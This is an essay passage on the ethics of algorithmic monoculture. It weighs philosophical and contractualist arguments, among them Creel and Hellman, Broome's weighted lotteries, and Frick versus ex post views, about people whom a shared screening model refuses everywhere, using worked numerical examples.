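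Hiring differs from this model because two firms can't hire the same person. Even with a shared ranking, most firms have to go further down the list and so try more people. To see whether this solves the problem, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. After each round, every firm learned how all the hired candidates had performed.

Under polyculture, the firms still hired better people over the 200 rounds than they did with an ordinary shared algorithm, and an observer with all their information made fewer mistakes about which candidates were the best. An ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information led to much better hires than polyculture and left the observer about equally well informed. Real firms rarely see how their competitors' employees perform, so they would probably learn more slowly than the simulated firms.

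A shared algorithm can also be designed to give chances to people it has little data on. Large platforms such as LinkedIn already experiment to some extent with what they show their users. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li, Raymond and Bergman that used hiring data from a Fortune 500 company to compare algorithms that ranked candidates only by estimated quality with one that gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was more uncertain. The algorithm that gave extra credit selected a more demographically diverse group, apparently because the quality of candidates from minority backgrounds was more uncertain.

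## Is being failed everywhere worse than the failures added up?

A shared model may treat the people it shuts out unfairly even if it leaves no more people without work than separate models would. In the worked case, the 600 people whom the shared model refused three times account for 1,800 failures. The total would be the same if 1,800 people had each been wrongly refused once, but most of us would probably find that less bad. Philosophers and computer scientists have explained this in several ways, which differ over who has a complaint and against whom.

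### Creel and Hellman's argument

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, write about employers and lenders, who are mostly free to choose people by whatever criteria they like. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. An employer or lender who rejects a qualified person for an arbitrary reason does not usually wrong that person.
2. If many employers or lenders rely on the same arbitrary rule, the people it misjudges lose a wide range of opportunities.
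3. Excluding someone from so much of an important area of life requires a justification.
4. An arbitrary rule cannot supply one.
5. So it is wrong to exclude people this widely by an arbitrary rule, even though no single rejection would be wrong.

Creel and Hellman call a selection method "arbitrary" if the evidence suggests that it serves the decider's own aims badly. They don't use the word to mean unpredictable or unconstrained by rules, as people sometimes do, because an algorithm follows rules and can give the same answer every time. A manager who wants good staff but interviews only people in purple shoelaces is being arbitrary in their sense. A single mistake doesn't make a method arbitrary, since every method makes some.

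Creel and Hellman think this manager doesn't wrong the people in black shoelaces. Those people could complain of arbitrariness only if the manager owed it to them to pursue the company's own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think anyone has such a duty. They do allow that an employer who promised to use certain criteria may wrong applicants by ignoring those criteria, and that courts owe defendants accuracy. Rejecting someone because of their race is also wrong, but not because it's arbitrary, since it would be just as wrong if it were profitable.

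Arbitrary rules can spread because models learn coincidences in their training data. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a set of loan records all happened to default. A model trained on those records may reject anyone who went to Williams, and if other lenders use the same records, their models may reject them too. A graduate whom one bank turns down then can't simply go to another.

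Creel and Hellman's argument depends mostly on the claim that such exclusion requires a justification. They say they don't argue for this claim because doing so would take a separate article or book, but they point to several moral theories that would support it, including theories about people's capabilities, their autonomy and the position of the worst off. They add that the concern grows with the share of decision-makers who use the rule and with the importance of what people lose.

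Arbitrariness matters less to the argument than its form suggests. Creel and Hellman say that a good shared rule does the same harm as an arbitrary one, and that its only justification, helping companies achieve their aims, may not be enough. They also describe a case in which accuracy doesn't settle who should lose out. Ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model recommends all of them except Juan, and another recommends all of them except Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, so an employer has no reason of its own to prefer either. If every employer happens to buy the model that rejects Juan, he loses every job, and nobody can tell him why it should be him and not Alice.

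### Why a fairness test can miss it

Most tests of whether an algorithm is fair compare groups, for example by checking that a model wrongly refuses the same share of men and women. Suppose that 5,000 men and 5,000 women, all of them qualified, apply to three institutions, and that each institution wrongly refuses 300 men and 300 women. All three institutions pass the test. If they use three models whose errors are independent, about one man and one woman will be wrongly refused by all three. If they share a model, 300 men and 300 women will be, but the test results will be the same either way.

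The same gap exists in other common tests, such as checking that a score predicts equally well for every group or that the model doesn't use race or sex. Testing smaller groups helps only if the people the model misjudges share a trait the auditor thinks to check. Creel and Hellman are concerned about even one person being misjudged repeatedly. They call such a person an "algorithmic Job", after the biblical figure who suffers one undeserved disaster after another.

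Some computer scientists reply that no test could protect such people, because any imperfect model could be called unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Creel and Hellman agree that getting those people wrong once is not unfair. They object to getting the same people wrong again and again, which a test of one model at one institution can't detect.

### Harm that grows with each refusal

There is a simpler reason why three failures for one person are worse than one failure each for three people. Toups and colleagues point out that getting one acceptance rather than none usually matters much more than getting two rather than one. Someone looking for a job or a voice assistant needs only one that works out.

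In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues cite research that long unemployment drains people's savings and damages their physical and mental health. They add that repeated rejection may lead some people to stop looking for work.

In the worked case, the result depends on how much worse being refused everywhere is than being refused once. The table sets the harm of one refusal at 1 and of two at 2, and varies the harm of three. The human judges err on 10% of cases and the models on 6%.

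| Harm of three refusals | Independent human judges | Three independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 3,020 | 1,804 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 3,070 | 1,815 | 6,000 |

If three refusals are three times as bad as one, sharing a model makes no difference to the total harm. If they are worse than that, the shared model does more harm than three independent models of the same accuracy. It does more harm than the less accurate human judges only if three refusals are more than about five times as bad as one. That seems easily true when someone needs a benefit to pay the rent, but false when three companies wrongly charge someone the same late fee, because the loss is just three times the fee.

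Someone who cares only about total harm can accept this explanation, because it requires adding up harms instead of failures and doesn't assume any special wrong. Other writers think people whom everyone excludes have a further complaint.

### Standing as an equal

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a leading defender of relational egalitarianism. On this view, a just society is one whose members relate to each other as equals, and how much each person has matters largely because it affects those relations. Employers may rank candidates, and companies in the same business will often agree about who is best, but one ranking should not dominate a whole sector so completely that some people can't work in it. Without access to work, education or credit, people can't take part in society as equals, and others may come to look down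 on them or gain power over them.

On this account, the harm has a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that autonomy means having enough sufficiently varied options. Being refused one job or loan therefore doesn't harm a person's autonomy, but being refused all of them does. They accept that being refused most of them may sometimes be enough to harm it.

This account fits the 400 people in the subgroup better than the other 200. The 400 share a trait, so other people could come to associate that trait with failure and treat everyone who has it as inferior. The other 200 have no known trait in common, and neighbours may not realize that the same model refused them all. They may still lose the income and work they need to take part as equals, but it is harder to see them as the bottom of a social hierarchy.

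### Narrow places

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin describes the problem in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone sees the people excluded. He calls a decision that controls access to later opportunities a "bottleneck", and judges it by its severity and legitimacy. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. Its legitimacy depends on how well its users can justify it.

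*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to algorithms. It begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which warriors have all the wealth and esteem in a society, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Suppose every child gets the same training and the contest correctly picks the best fighters. A child with a gift for music could still object that there is only one way to live well and that it requires a talent for fighting.

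Severity can therefore justify intervention even where a bottleneck is legitimate, and the paper gives severity priority. But sharing an algorithm doesn't always create a severe bottleneck. Jain and colleagues imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and a free choice of work, and excludes a different 1% each year, so those who miss out soon get another chance. Conversely, a hundred different algorithms that all favour the same small group would shut everyone else out. In their view, variety among algorithms is valuable only if it gives different kinds of people access to things those people value.

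On this account, we can't judge the worked case without knowing what alternatives the 600 have. The shared model is a severe bottleneck for them if the three institutions are the only ones that pay a benefit, but a mild one if the institutions are three employers among 500.

### An arrangement the excluded could reject

Hedden and Raghavan summarize an unpublished manuscript in which Creel gives a contractualist version of the objection. Contractualists ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principles behind an arrangement. Creel thinks that people whom a shared algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject the principles behind it if a feasible alternative imposes little burden and reduces such exclusion instead of shifting it to someone else. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

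The condition about moving the exclusion matters because, with a fixed number of jobs, any alternative seems to move it to other people. Creel avoids this problem by counting chances instead of jobs. On her account, an applicant has had a chance if the algorithm's score guarantees that a human will consider the application. More people can get such a chance when firms screen differently from one another.

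Hedden and Raghavan think this is the wrong definition of a chance. A sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season started, and an applicant screened out by the software had a chance while preparing the application. This seems right for a first application, but it is less convincing for a second if the next employer uses the same model on the same stored game results, as some of pymetrics' clients did. Unlike a team starting a new season, this applicant has already lost. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues note that people who apply to two employers might reasonably expect two separate evaluations. If the employers encouraged that expectation, the applicant may also have the kind of complaint that Creel and Hellman allow even against a single employer.

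### A chance as the next best thing

The philosopher John Broome gives a different reason to care about chances. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) uses his theory to argue that institutions should often choose partly by lottery.

In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to something if fairness is a reason for them to have it, perhaps because they need it or deserve it. Suppose two patients need a kidney equally and have waited equally long, but only one kidney is available. If a hospital simply gives it to one of them, it overrides the other's claim. Unlike a right, a claim doesn't settle who gets the kidney, but an unsatisfied claim still counts for something, even after the hospital has calculated the benefits. The hospital can't divide the kidney, but it can give each patient an equal chance of it. Broome calls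 this a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim, the next best thing to getting the kidney.

Claims are often unequal, and Broome thinks it would be odd if someone whose claim was only slightly weaker should get no chance at all. He therefore recommends a weighted lottery. As Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, describes the proposal, each person's relative chance should match the relative strength of their claim. If claim *i* has strength c_i, that person's chance of winning a single prize is

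c_i / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n)

Suppose two students with claims of strength 6 and 4 apply for the same three travel grants, and either can win more than one. If every committee picks the stronger applicant, the weaker one gets nothing. If each committee instead holds its own lottery, weighted by the strength of the claims, the weaker student has a 40% chance of winning each grant and a 21.6% chance of getting nothing (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The stronger student's chance of getting nothing rises from zero to 6.4%.

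Critics object that nobody can calculate how strong people's claims are. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation has this difficulty, and that uncertainty makes it worse to give some people no chance. In one standard dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have recorded characteristics that occur among both high and low earners. An institution that relies on a model that always ranks such people in the same order is treating a guess as knowledge, and if many institutions use the same model, its mistakes harm the same people each time.

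Their paper fits awkwardly with *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, which Creel also co-wrote. If merit gives the best candidate for a vacancy a claim to the job, an employer who rejects that person because of their shoelaces seems to treat them unfairly, even if no other employer does the same. Anyone who accepts Broome's view of merit therefore has reason to doubt the first step of Creel and Hellman's argument.

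### Hedden and Raghavan's replies

Hedden and Raghavan point out that Broome's case for equal chances is strongest when claims are equal, but job candidates differ in merit. They find that Broome gives no argument for extending chances to people with weaker claims, and only remarks that denying them any chance would be implausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. The answer may depend on how far apart the candidates are. It seems harsh to give no chance to someone who is only slightly behind, but much less harsh to give none to someone who can't do the job.

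A shared model also doesn't have to be deterministic, so an objection to fixed chances isn't an objection to sharing a model. This argument defends monoculture in general, but it doesn't help people rejected by a deterministic model already in use. Anyone who makes it also concedes that some randomness might make such a model fairer.

Even if everyone ought to have some chance, an arrangement that gives everyone some chance isn't always closer to the ideal. Suppose that fairness requires chances of 90% for one candidate and 10% for another. A model that always picks the first candidate misses each figure by 10 percentage points, while a coin toss misses each by 40. Hedden and Raghavan compare preferring the coin toss because it gives both candidates a chance to closing soup kitchens because a perfectly just society wouldn't have any. But their comparison in percentage points treats the difference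 between a 10% chance and none like any other 10-point difference. Jain and colleagues make it a separate condition of fairness that everyone with a claim has some chance, and the coin toss meets that condition while the model doesn't.

Finally, different people may miss out each year if a shared algorithm updates its rankings, as Hedden and Raghavan expect. They accept that polyculture has an extra source of variation, the order in which firms hire. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the firm that hires second decides whether B or C gets the remaining job. But if polyculture judges people more accurately, its judgments may also be steadier, so the same people could miss out for longer.

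How quickly exclusion shifts from one person to another probably depends on what people are competing for. When help is allocated by need, receiving it this year usually weakens a person's claim next year. When jobs are allocated by merit, getting one often strengthens a person's later claims, because it gives them experience and a better record. An algorithm that responds to recent job performance can't help someone who hasn't had a job.

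### The 600

Broome's theory doesn't explain what is wrong in the worked case as described. A chance is a substitute for something that can't go to everyone, but each institution in the example can accept everyone who qualifies. The 600 are owed acceptance, and a chance of it would be a poor substitute.

The theory does apply if grants are scarce. Suppose each institution can afford only 9,400 grants for 10,000 equally deserving people, and a person may receive one from all three. Fairness then requires giving everyone a 94% chance at each institution. Separate lotteries would leave about two people with no grant, while the shared model leaves 600. Hedden and Raghavan's point about unequal merit doesn't apply here, because everyone's claim is equally strong.

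Creel and Hellman's argument also needs adjusting. The shared model makes fewer errors than the human judges, so an institution that switches to it serves its own aims well, and the model is therefore not arbitrary by their definition. The first step of their argument also fails for benefits offices, because an office that refuses someone legally entitled to a payment wrongs them even if every other office pays.

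The best explanation seems to combine rising harm with the fact that a better arrangement exists. Three independent models of the same accuracy would fail almost nobody everywhere. The institutions' interest in accuracy is therefore a reason to replace the human judges, but not a reason to all use the same model. Sharing a model might save the institutions money, but each of the 600 could reasonably ask whether the saving justifies the harm to them. Because nobody competes for places, helping the 600 wouldn't move the harm to others. In a market with a fixed number of jobs it often would, and their complaint would be much weaker.

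It would also be weaker if no independent models existed. Models from different companies often fail the same people, so buying from three suppliers might leave far more than two people with nothing. The 600 would then be asking for something that might cost much more than a second contract.

### When everyone is right to refuse

Some people are rejected everywhere because every decision-maker judges them correctly, such as a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam. Kim and colleagues accept that such exclusion may be fine, but Creel and Hellman hold that losing many opportunities harms a person whether or not the rule that excludes them is a good one.

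These views are compatible if we separate the harm from the complaint. A person without a job has the same rent to pay whether the employers were right or wrong, but only someone they misjudged can ask them to correct the mistake.

That person may still have a complaint about how society distributes opportunities. The would-be lawyer's complaint is weak, because they can retake the exam or do other work. The complaint is much stronger for the musical child in the warrior society, or for a person who can't do any available job well enough for an employer to want them, if income and respect depend on having a job. Their complaint is that too much depends on one kind of success, and a more accurate model wouldn't change that. Using a variety of models might get them hired, but only if one made a mistake.

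## Do identified victims have a stronger claim than statistical ones?

In the worked case, nobody can say beforehand which 10 or so people the judges will refuse three times, but anyone with the model and the files could list the 600 people the model will refuse. If harming people who can be identified in advance is worse than harming people who can't, switching to the model is worse than it looks from the numbers alone.

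In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people would flood the post office with small change to pay for one six-year-old girl's operation, but that few would shed a tear if a loss of tax revenue let hospitals decline and slightly more patients died. Whether people favour identified victims is a psychological question, separate from the philosophical question of whether they should.

### Do people favour identified victims?

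In 2003 Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested a minimal kind of identification. Some players in their experiment lost their money in a random draw, and others could share theirs with one of the losers. The givers never learned who the recipient was, but they gave more if the recipient had already been picked at random than if the pick was about to happen. In a second experiment, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity had already chosen the family than when it had yet to choose. The 600 are identified in roughly this minimal way, since the files already determine who they are, though nobody has seen their faces.

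Later evidence suggests that the general tendency is weak. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would account for 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. In 2024 two teams reported larger replications of well-known experiments, and neither found an effect. Maier and colleagues compared appeals about a named girl with appeals based on statistics, and Majumder and colleagues asked 2,003 people about sick children with or without identifying details.

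The replications make it less convincing to suggest, as a defender of shared models might, that unease about systematic error is only this bias. A bias that barely appears when people see names and photographs is unlikely to explain strong unease about 600 people whose names and photographs they haven't seen. But the replications don't show that the unease is justified, and they also make it harder to argue that identified victims matter more simply because everybody feels that they do. Neither team repeated Small and Loewenstein's draw, which is the closest match to the worked case.

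Stefánsson argues in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* that there is a good reason to favour identified victims over statistical ones, while accepting that faulty statistical reasoning may often explain the preference.

### Discounting a complaint by its odds

Much of the philosophical debate takes place among contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon in asking whether an act can be justified to each person it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them up. If we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we should save Ann, because nobody else's complaint is nearly as strong. This method gives clear answers when we know what will happen to whom, but it is less clear how strong a complaint someone has when they face only a risk of harm.

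Johann Frick (2015) answers with ex ante contractualism, the view that a person's complaint against a risk is their complaint against the harm, discounted by the odds that it won't happen. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the view through Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless we give all of them the same vaccine.

| | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
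| Vaccine 1 | All survive, but each has one paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 known children, whose genes make the vaccine useless, die |

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so a parent who cared only about that child would choose it over Vaccine 1. This is true for all million children, so we can tell each of them that we did what was best for them given what we knew. We can't say that to the 1,000 children whom we know Vaccine 3 will fail.

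An ex post contractualist instead judges each vaccine by its outcome. About 1,000 children will die with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. On this view, Vaccine 1 is the right choice and there is little moral difference between the other two.

### The worked case, with and without a list

We can apply Frick's view to the worked case using the earlier scale, on which one wrong refusal is a harm of 1. We count three wrong refusals as a harm of either 3 or 10. The table shows each person's expected harm.

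| | If three refusals count as 3 | If three refusals count as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the judges | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Anyone, with the model, if there is no list | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Someone on the list, with the model | 3 | 10 |
| Someone not on the list, with the model | 0 | 0 |

Without a list, everyone has the same prospects, ignoring what people could infer from belonging to the subgroup. The model is then the right choice if three refusals count as 3, because it lowers everyone's expected harm, but the judges are the right choice if three refusals count as 10. The answer changes at about 5, as it does for total harm. Once there is a list, each of the 600 people on it has a complaint that is not discounted for probability, which is far stronger than any complaint the other 9,400 have against the judges. Frick's view then favours the judges at either value.

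Frick accepts that an institution may act in ignorance if finding out more would cost too much. This is a reasonable defence for a health service that would need an expensive genetic test for every child. It is weaker for these institutions, because running a program on stored files costs very little. The main expense would be learning which refusals are mistakes.

Ex ante contractualism could justify selecting a few people at random for painful medical experiments, an awkward consequence that Scanlon noticed early on. Such a rule could be in everybody's interest beforehand, because each person would probably benefit from the research and escape the experiments. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes Frick's solution, the "decomposition test", which requires each voluntary act in a multi-stage policy to be justifiable to each person at the time of that act. The random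 selection might pass this test, but forcing an unwilling person to undergo the experiments would fail it.

The test makes the shared model harder to defend. Agreeing to adopt it might be in everyone's interest while nobody knows whom it will wrongly refuse. But once the first institution has sent its letters, the second can learn from the first exactly whom it is about to refuse. It can't learn this when judges decide, because it will probably correct the first institution's mistake.

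### Lost records

Rüger thinks Frick's view depends too much on what we happen to know. Suppose a laboratory has tested every child for the gene that makes Vaccine 3 useless, found exactly 1,000 who have it, and then lost the records. On Frick's view, we may now give the vaccine because, as far as anyone knows, each child has a 99.9% chance of being fine. If a technician recovers the records, we may no longer give it, even though the same children would die in either case.

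Suppose there are two such vaccines, each useless for a different 1,000 children whom nobody can name. We have no reason to prefer one to the other. Rüger argues that if we choose one and the laboratory then recovers the records identifying the children it would fail, switching to the other would arbitrarily favour those children over the ones the other vaccine would fail.

In another of Rüger's examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and we must choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one weak box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the 25 strong ones, their occupants survive but are slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we must save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected level of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the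 strong ones, so Frick's view favours letting one person die to spare 25 others a minor injury. Contractualists reject adding up harms precisely to avoid trades like this.

In the worked case too, if three refusals count as 3, Frick's view favours the model until somebody prints the list, and then it favours the judges, even though printing the list doesn't change what happens to anyone.

Rüger would have contractualists look at outcomes instead, with suitable amendments. With 10,000 applicants, the chance that the judges refuse at least one person everywhere is 99.995%, so under either option someone will almost certainly have the complaint of being refused three times. Rüger finds it plausible that when the strongest complaints are equal, the number of people who have them should break the tie. About 10 people have this complaint against the judges and 600 have it against the model, so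 the judges are preferable, with or without a list.

This answer doesn't depend on how bad three refusals are, which seems mistaken when the harm is mild. In the late-fees example, the judges do more total harm than the model, yet the ex post view still favours the judges. Contractualists can avoid this result by counting overall well-being as a separate reason. Frick does this elsewhere, and Rüger points out that ex post contractualists may do it too, but has misgivings about a theory that needs correcting so often.

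Suikkanen retells another of Frick's objections to the ex post view. If a child called Clara were the only patient, it would make sense to give her Vaccine 2, and she would have no complaint if she were unlucky. An ex post contractualist has to say that an unlucky child among a million has a complaint, because even if that child had been spared, someone else would have died. It is hard to see why the fate of other possible victims should strengthen this child's complaint.

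### The doomed and the luckless

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) looks for a position between these two. Steuwer starts from a series of cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who favours the ex post view, and adds a final case. In each case, a government can avert a disaster by either of two methods. One will certainly cost Bob Johnson, a Floridian, a leg, and the other endangers 40 million Californians.

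| Case | The danger to Californians | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud will kill the one person who has a certain genetic predisposition | 100% |
| Wheel | A random roulette wheel in the sky will kill exactly one person | 100% |
| Guns | A separate gun points at each person and has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63% |
| Gas | There is a 1 in 40 million chance that a gas will kill everyone | 1 in 40 million |

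The expected number of deaths is one in every case. Steuwer therefore suggests that ex post contractualists should want to accept the principle of Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. It requires us to treat cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how losses are spread across the possible outcomes. A death is just as bad for the person who dies no matter how many others die too.

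But ex post contractualists also need a way to handle harms that may not happen. The natural method is to take the complaint of the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, and discount it by the chance that nobody dies. The complaint then has full strength in Wheel, 63% of its strength in Guns and almost none in Gas. To treat Gas like Wheel, ex post contractualists would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints. They would then have trouble explaining why, in Scanlon's own example, we can't leave a man suffering electric shocks in a television transmitter room so that millions of viewers can watch a football match.

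The same difficulty arises with shared models. Compare the model that fails 600 fixed people with the one from the first section that has a 6% chance of refusing everybody everywhere. Both fail 600 people on average, but the worst-off person's complaint against the second is only 6% as strong. An ex post contractualist who discounts in this way and never adds up complaints would therefore object to the second far less. They would even prefer it to the judges, who exclude only 10 people on average but almost certainly refuse at least one person everywhere.

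Steuwer's own view, "objective ex ante contractualism", discounts complaints only for real chance, not for ignorance. In Dust, genes have already determined who will die, so that person can object to a 100% risk even though nobody knows their name. In Wheel, the victim could be anyone until the wheel stops, so Steuwer's view discounts each person's complaint. Steuwer would save the Californian in Dust at the cost of Bob Johnson's leg, but would let the wheel spin.

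Steuwer defends the distinction by imagining the president explaining the decision to the victim. An apology to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" is addressed to one particular person, even without a name. An apology to whoever the wheel will hit isn't addressed to anybody yet. The president can also at least tell the wheel's victim that things might have gone the other way, which wouldn't be true for someone who was certain to be harmed.

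A story from the Second World War, which its source could not confirm, closely resembles the choice between judges and model. Pilots at an Allied air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. A rejected plan would have sent half of them out with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and let the other half stay behind. Expected deaths would have fallen from 75% to 50%, but those sent out would have been certain to die. Steuwer thinks the objection to dooming people best explains why the plan seems repellent. The philosopher Nir Eyal suggests instead that the plan is repellent because the commanders themselves would be killing the pilots. Steuwer replies that letting the flights go ahead would be just as wrong if saboteurs had drained the fuel.

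On Steuwer's view, the 600 are doomed whether or not anyone has printed the list, because the model and their files already determine the result. If the judges' mistakes happen by real chance, their victims are luckless, and the judges are preferable. But only some human error happens by chance. An applicant whose file is already on the desk of an interviewer who always marks down career gaps is as doomed as anyone on the list, at least at that institution. Rüger also doubts that real chances exist in physics. If they don't, even the victims of a judge's bad mood are doomed.

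The view is also demanding. Three independent models would leave only about two people with nothing, but if the models are deterministic, those two have no chance of getting anything. The less accurate judges would still be preferable unless the smaller complaints of many other people can outweigh theirs. Steuwer does allow complaints to add up when they are close enough in strength to the ones they compete with.

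### Gun and Box

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, rejects the equal-treatment principle for a different reason. Suppose someone must choose between two acts:

- **Gun:** fire a revolver once at a person. One of its six chambers holds a bullet, and the cylinder has already been spun.
- **Box:** destroy an opaque box. There is a one-in-six chance that someone is inside.

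Each act has a one-in-six chance of killing one person, so the principle implies that we should treat them alike, perhaps by tossing a coin. Zameska argues that a contractualist must destroy the box, because contractualism rests on the value of relationships between actual people, and we owe a justification only to people who exist. If the box is full, either choice is justifiable, because two real people have equally strong complaints. If the box is empty, firing the gun puts a real person at risk and protects nobody. Destroying the box is therefore justifiable in all six possible situations, and firing the gun in only one. If someone tossed a coin, there would be a five-in-twelve chance that the box was empty and they fired the gun.

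Zameska calls the position of the person facing the gun a "definite standpoint", since we know that somebody occupies it. The position of the person in the box is an "indefinite standpoint". Both the bullet and the box's contents are already settled by the time of the choice, so the difference isn't that one risk is real and the other only a matter of ignorance.

The argument supports favouring identified victims only to a limited extent. We know that a trapped miner exists, but there may be no one whom a safety programme would save. Identifying someone matters only because it shows that there is a person to whom we owe a justification, so a name or a photograph adds nothing if we already know that such a person exists.

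One objection is that the argument still seems to support destroying the box over exposing one person to a one-in-six risk, even if the box has a one-in-six chance of holding a hundred people. Zameska replies that this comes from contractualists' general refusal to add up complaints, and accepts that some readers may take it as an objection to contractualism itself. On this argument, the risk of acting unjustifiably is also more serious than the risk of killing someone. People who care mainly about what happens to the potential victims have little reason to agree.

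The distinction between identified and statistical victims matters less in the worked case than it first appears to. All 10,000 applicants exist, and each is in the position of the person facing the gun, whether the institutions use the judges or the model. The 600 therefore get no special priority over the 10, and an ex post contractualist has only the numbers to decide by, which favour the judges. The distinction could matter if an institution had to choose between a current applicant and people who may never apply.

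### Adding up small risks

None of these contractualist views gives much weight to the number of people at risk unless complaints are tied. Francis (2024) thinks this is a mistake in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Suppose a random draw will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers unless we stop it, but stopping it means letting one Californian die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 risk, so Frick's view favours saving the Californian. Francis considers this plainly wrong. Frick would add a separate reason, based on well-being, to save the 800, but Francis replies that if such reasons are enough to reach the right answers, we may not need the contractualist ones.

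Francis also rejects the ex post view. Imagine 99 million people each hold one of 100 million lottery tickets, and whoever holds the drawn ticket will die. We can either stop the draw or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. An ex post contractualist would treat the draw like a 99% risk of death to one person and stop it. But if Bill were the only person with a ticket, his risk of 1 in 100 million would not justify leaving all those fingers broken. Giving tickets to other people doesn't increase Bill's risk, and none of them has a stronger claim than he does, so nobody has the strong claim against the draw that the ex post view relies on.

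Francis's alternative is a version of partial aggregation, the view that many serious harms can outweigh a few graver ones but no number of headaches can outweigh a death. It separates two properties of a claim that other views treat as one. The worst that could happen to a person determines whether their claim is serious enough to count, while their expected loss determines how much the claim adds to the total and whether it can stop lesser claims from counting. A small risk of death therefore counts even against a certain death, but only many such risks together can outweigh it.

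In the worked case, if the list exists and three refusals count as 3, each of the 600 expects to lose 2.7 from the switch to the model, or 1,620 in total. Each of the other 9,400 expects to gain 0.3, or 2,820 in total. The claims of the 9,400 are small, but they count because the judges might refuse any of these people everywhere. The total gain is larger than the total loss, so the model is preferable. If three refusals count as 10, the claims of the 600 add up to about 5,816 and those of the others to about 2,886, so the judges are preferable. Comparing the totals would give the same results without a list.

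This view also has a drawback, since it can favour sparing many people a migraine over saving one random person's life. Francis argues that we already accept something similar. Pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems may cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, going by the industry's share of the world economy, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should do without the systems. The answer would seem different if the victims were a few known people with a rare allergy.

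### Complaining about the risk itself

Suikkanen tries to combine the ex ante and ex post views by counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they lived under. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the risk. If it does fire, Smith can object to both the risk and the harm, and a contractualist may add these complaints together because they belong to the same person.

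This allows an ex post contractualist to choose Vaccine 2. A child who dies after being given Vaccine 2 has the stronger complaint about harm, but faced only a small risk of dying. A child given Vaccine 1 was certain to end up with a paralysed leg. If the risk counts for enough, the child with the paralysed leg has the stronger complaint overall. Suikkanen notes that for any plausible ranking of such cases, some way of weighing risks will produce it. This protects the view from counterexamples, but we can't use the view to settle a hard case until we have decided how much risk matters.

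In the worked case, someone refused everywhere suffers the same harm from the judges as from the model, so the choice between them depends on the risk. If we go by the average person's risk, the model is preferable when three refusals count as 3, and the judges are preferable when they count as 10. But Suikkanen also suggests that doomed children live under a more serious risk than luckless ones. If that applies to the 600, whose refusals were certain from the start, the judges are preferable whichever number is used.

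### The first chance is worth most

Stefánsson gives a reason for favouring identified victims that doesn't depend on contractualism. Stefánsson argues that raising a person's chance of survival from 0 to 10% usually does more moral good than raising it from 80% to 90%, much as a first pair of shoes is worth more to someone than a fourth.

Suppose, for example, that the moral value of a chance is its square root. We can either rescue a trapped miner, whose chance of survival would rise from 0 to 1, or make the mine safer, which would raise every other miner's chance from 97% to 98%. The rescue adds 1 unit of value, and the safety measures add about 0.005 per miner. The rescue is then better if there are fewer than about 198 other miners, even though safety measures for 197 miners would save nearly two lives on average. With millions of miners, the safety measures would clearly be better.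 Stefánsson counts this as an advantage over Frick's view, which favours the trapped miner however many others are at risk, unless another principle overrides this.

The trapped miner's priority also shrinks when everyone is in danger. If the safety measures raised the other miners' chances of survival from 40% to 41%, protecting only about 128 of them would outweigh saving him. Stefánsson thinks this is right, because a poor country where many people die young has less reason to spend heavily on a few identified patients.

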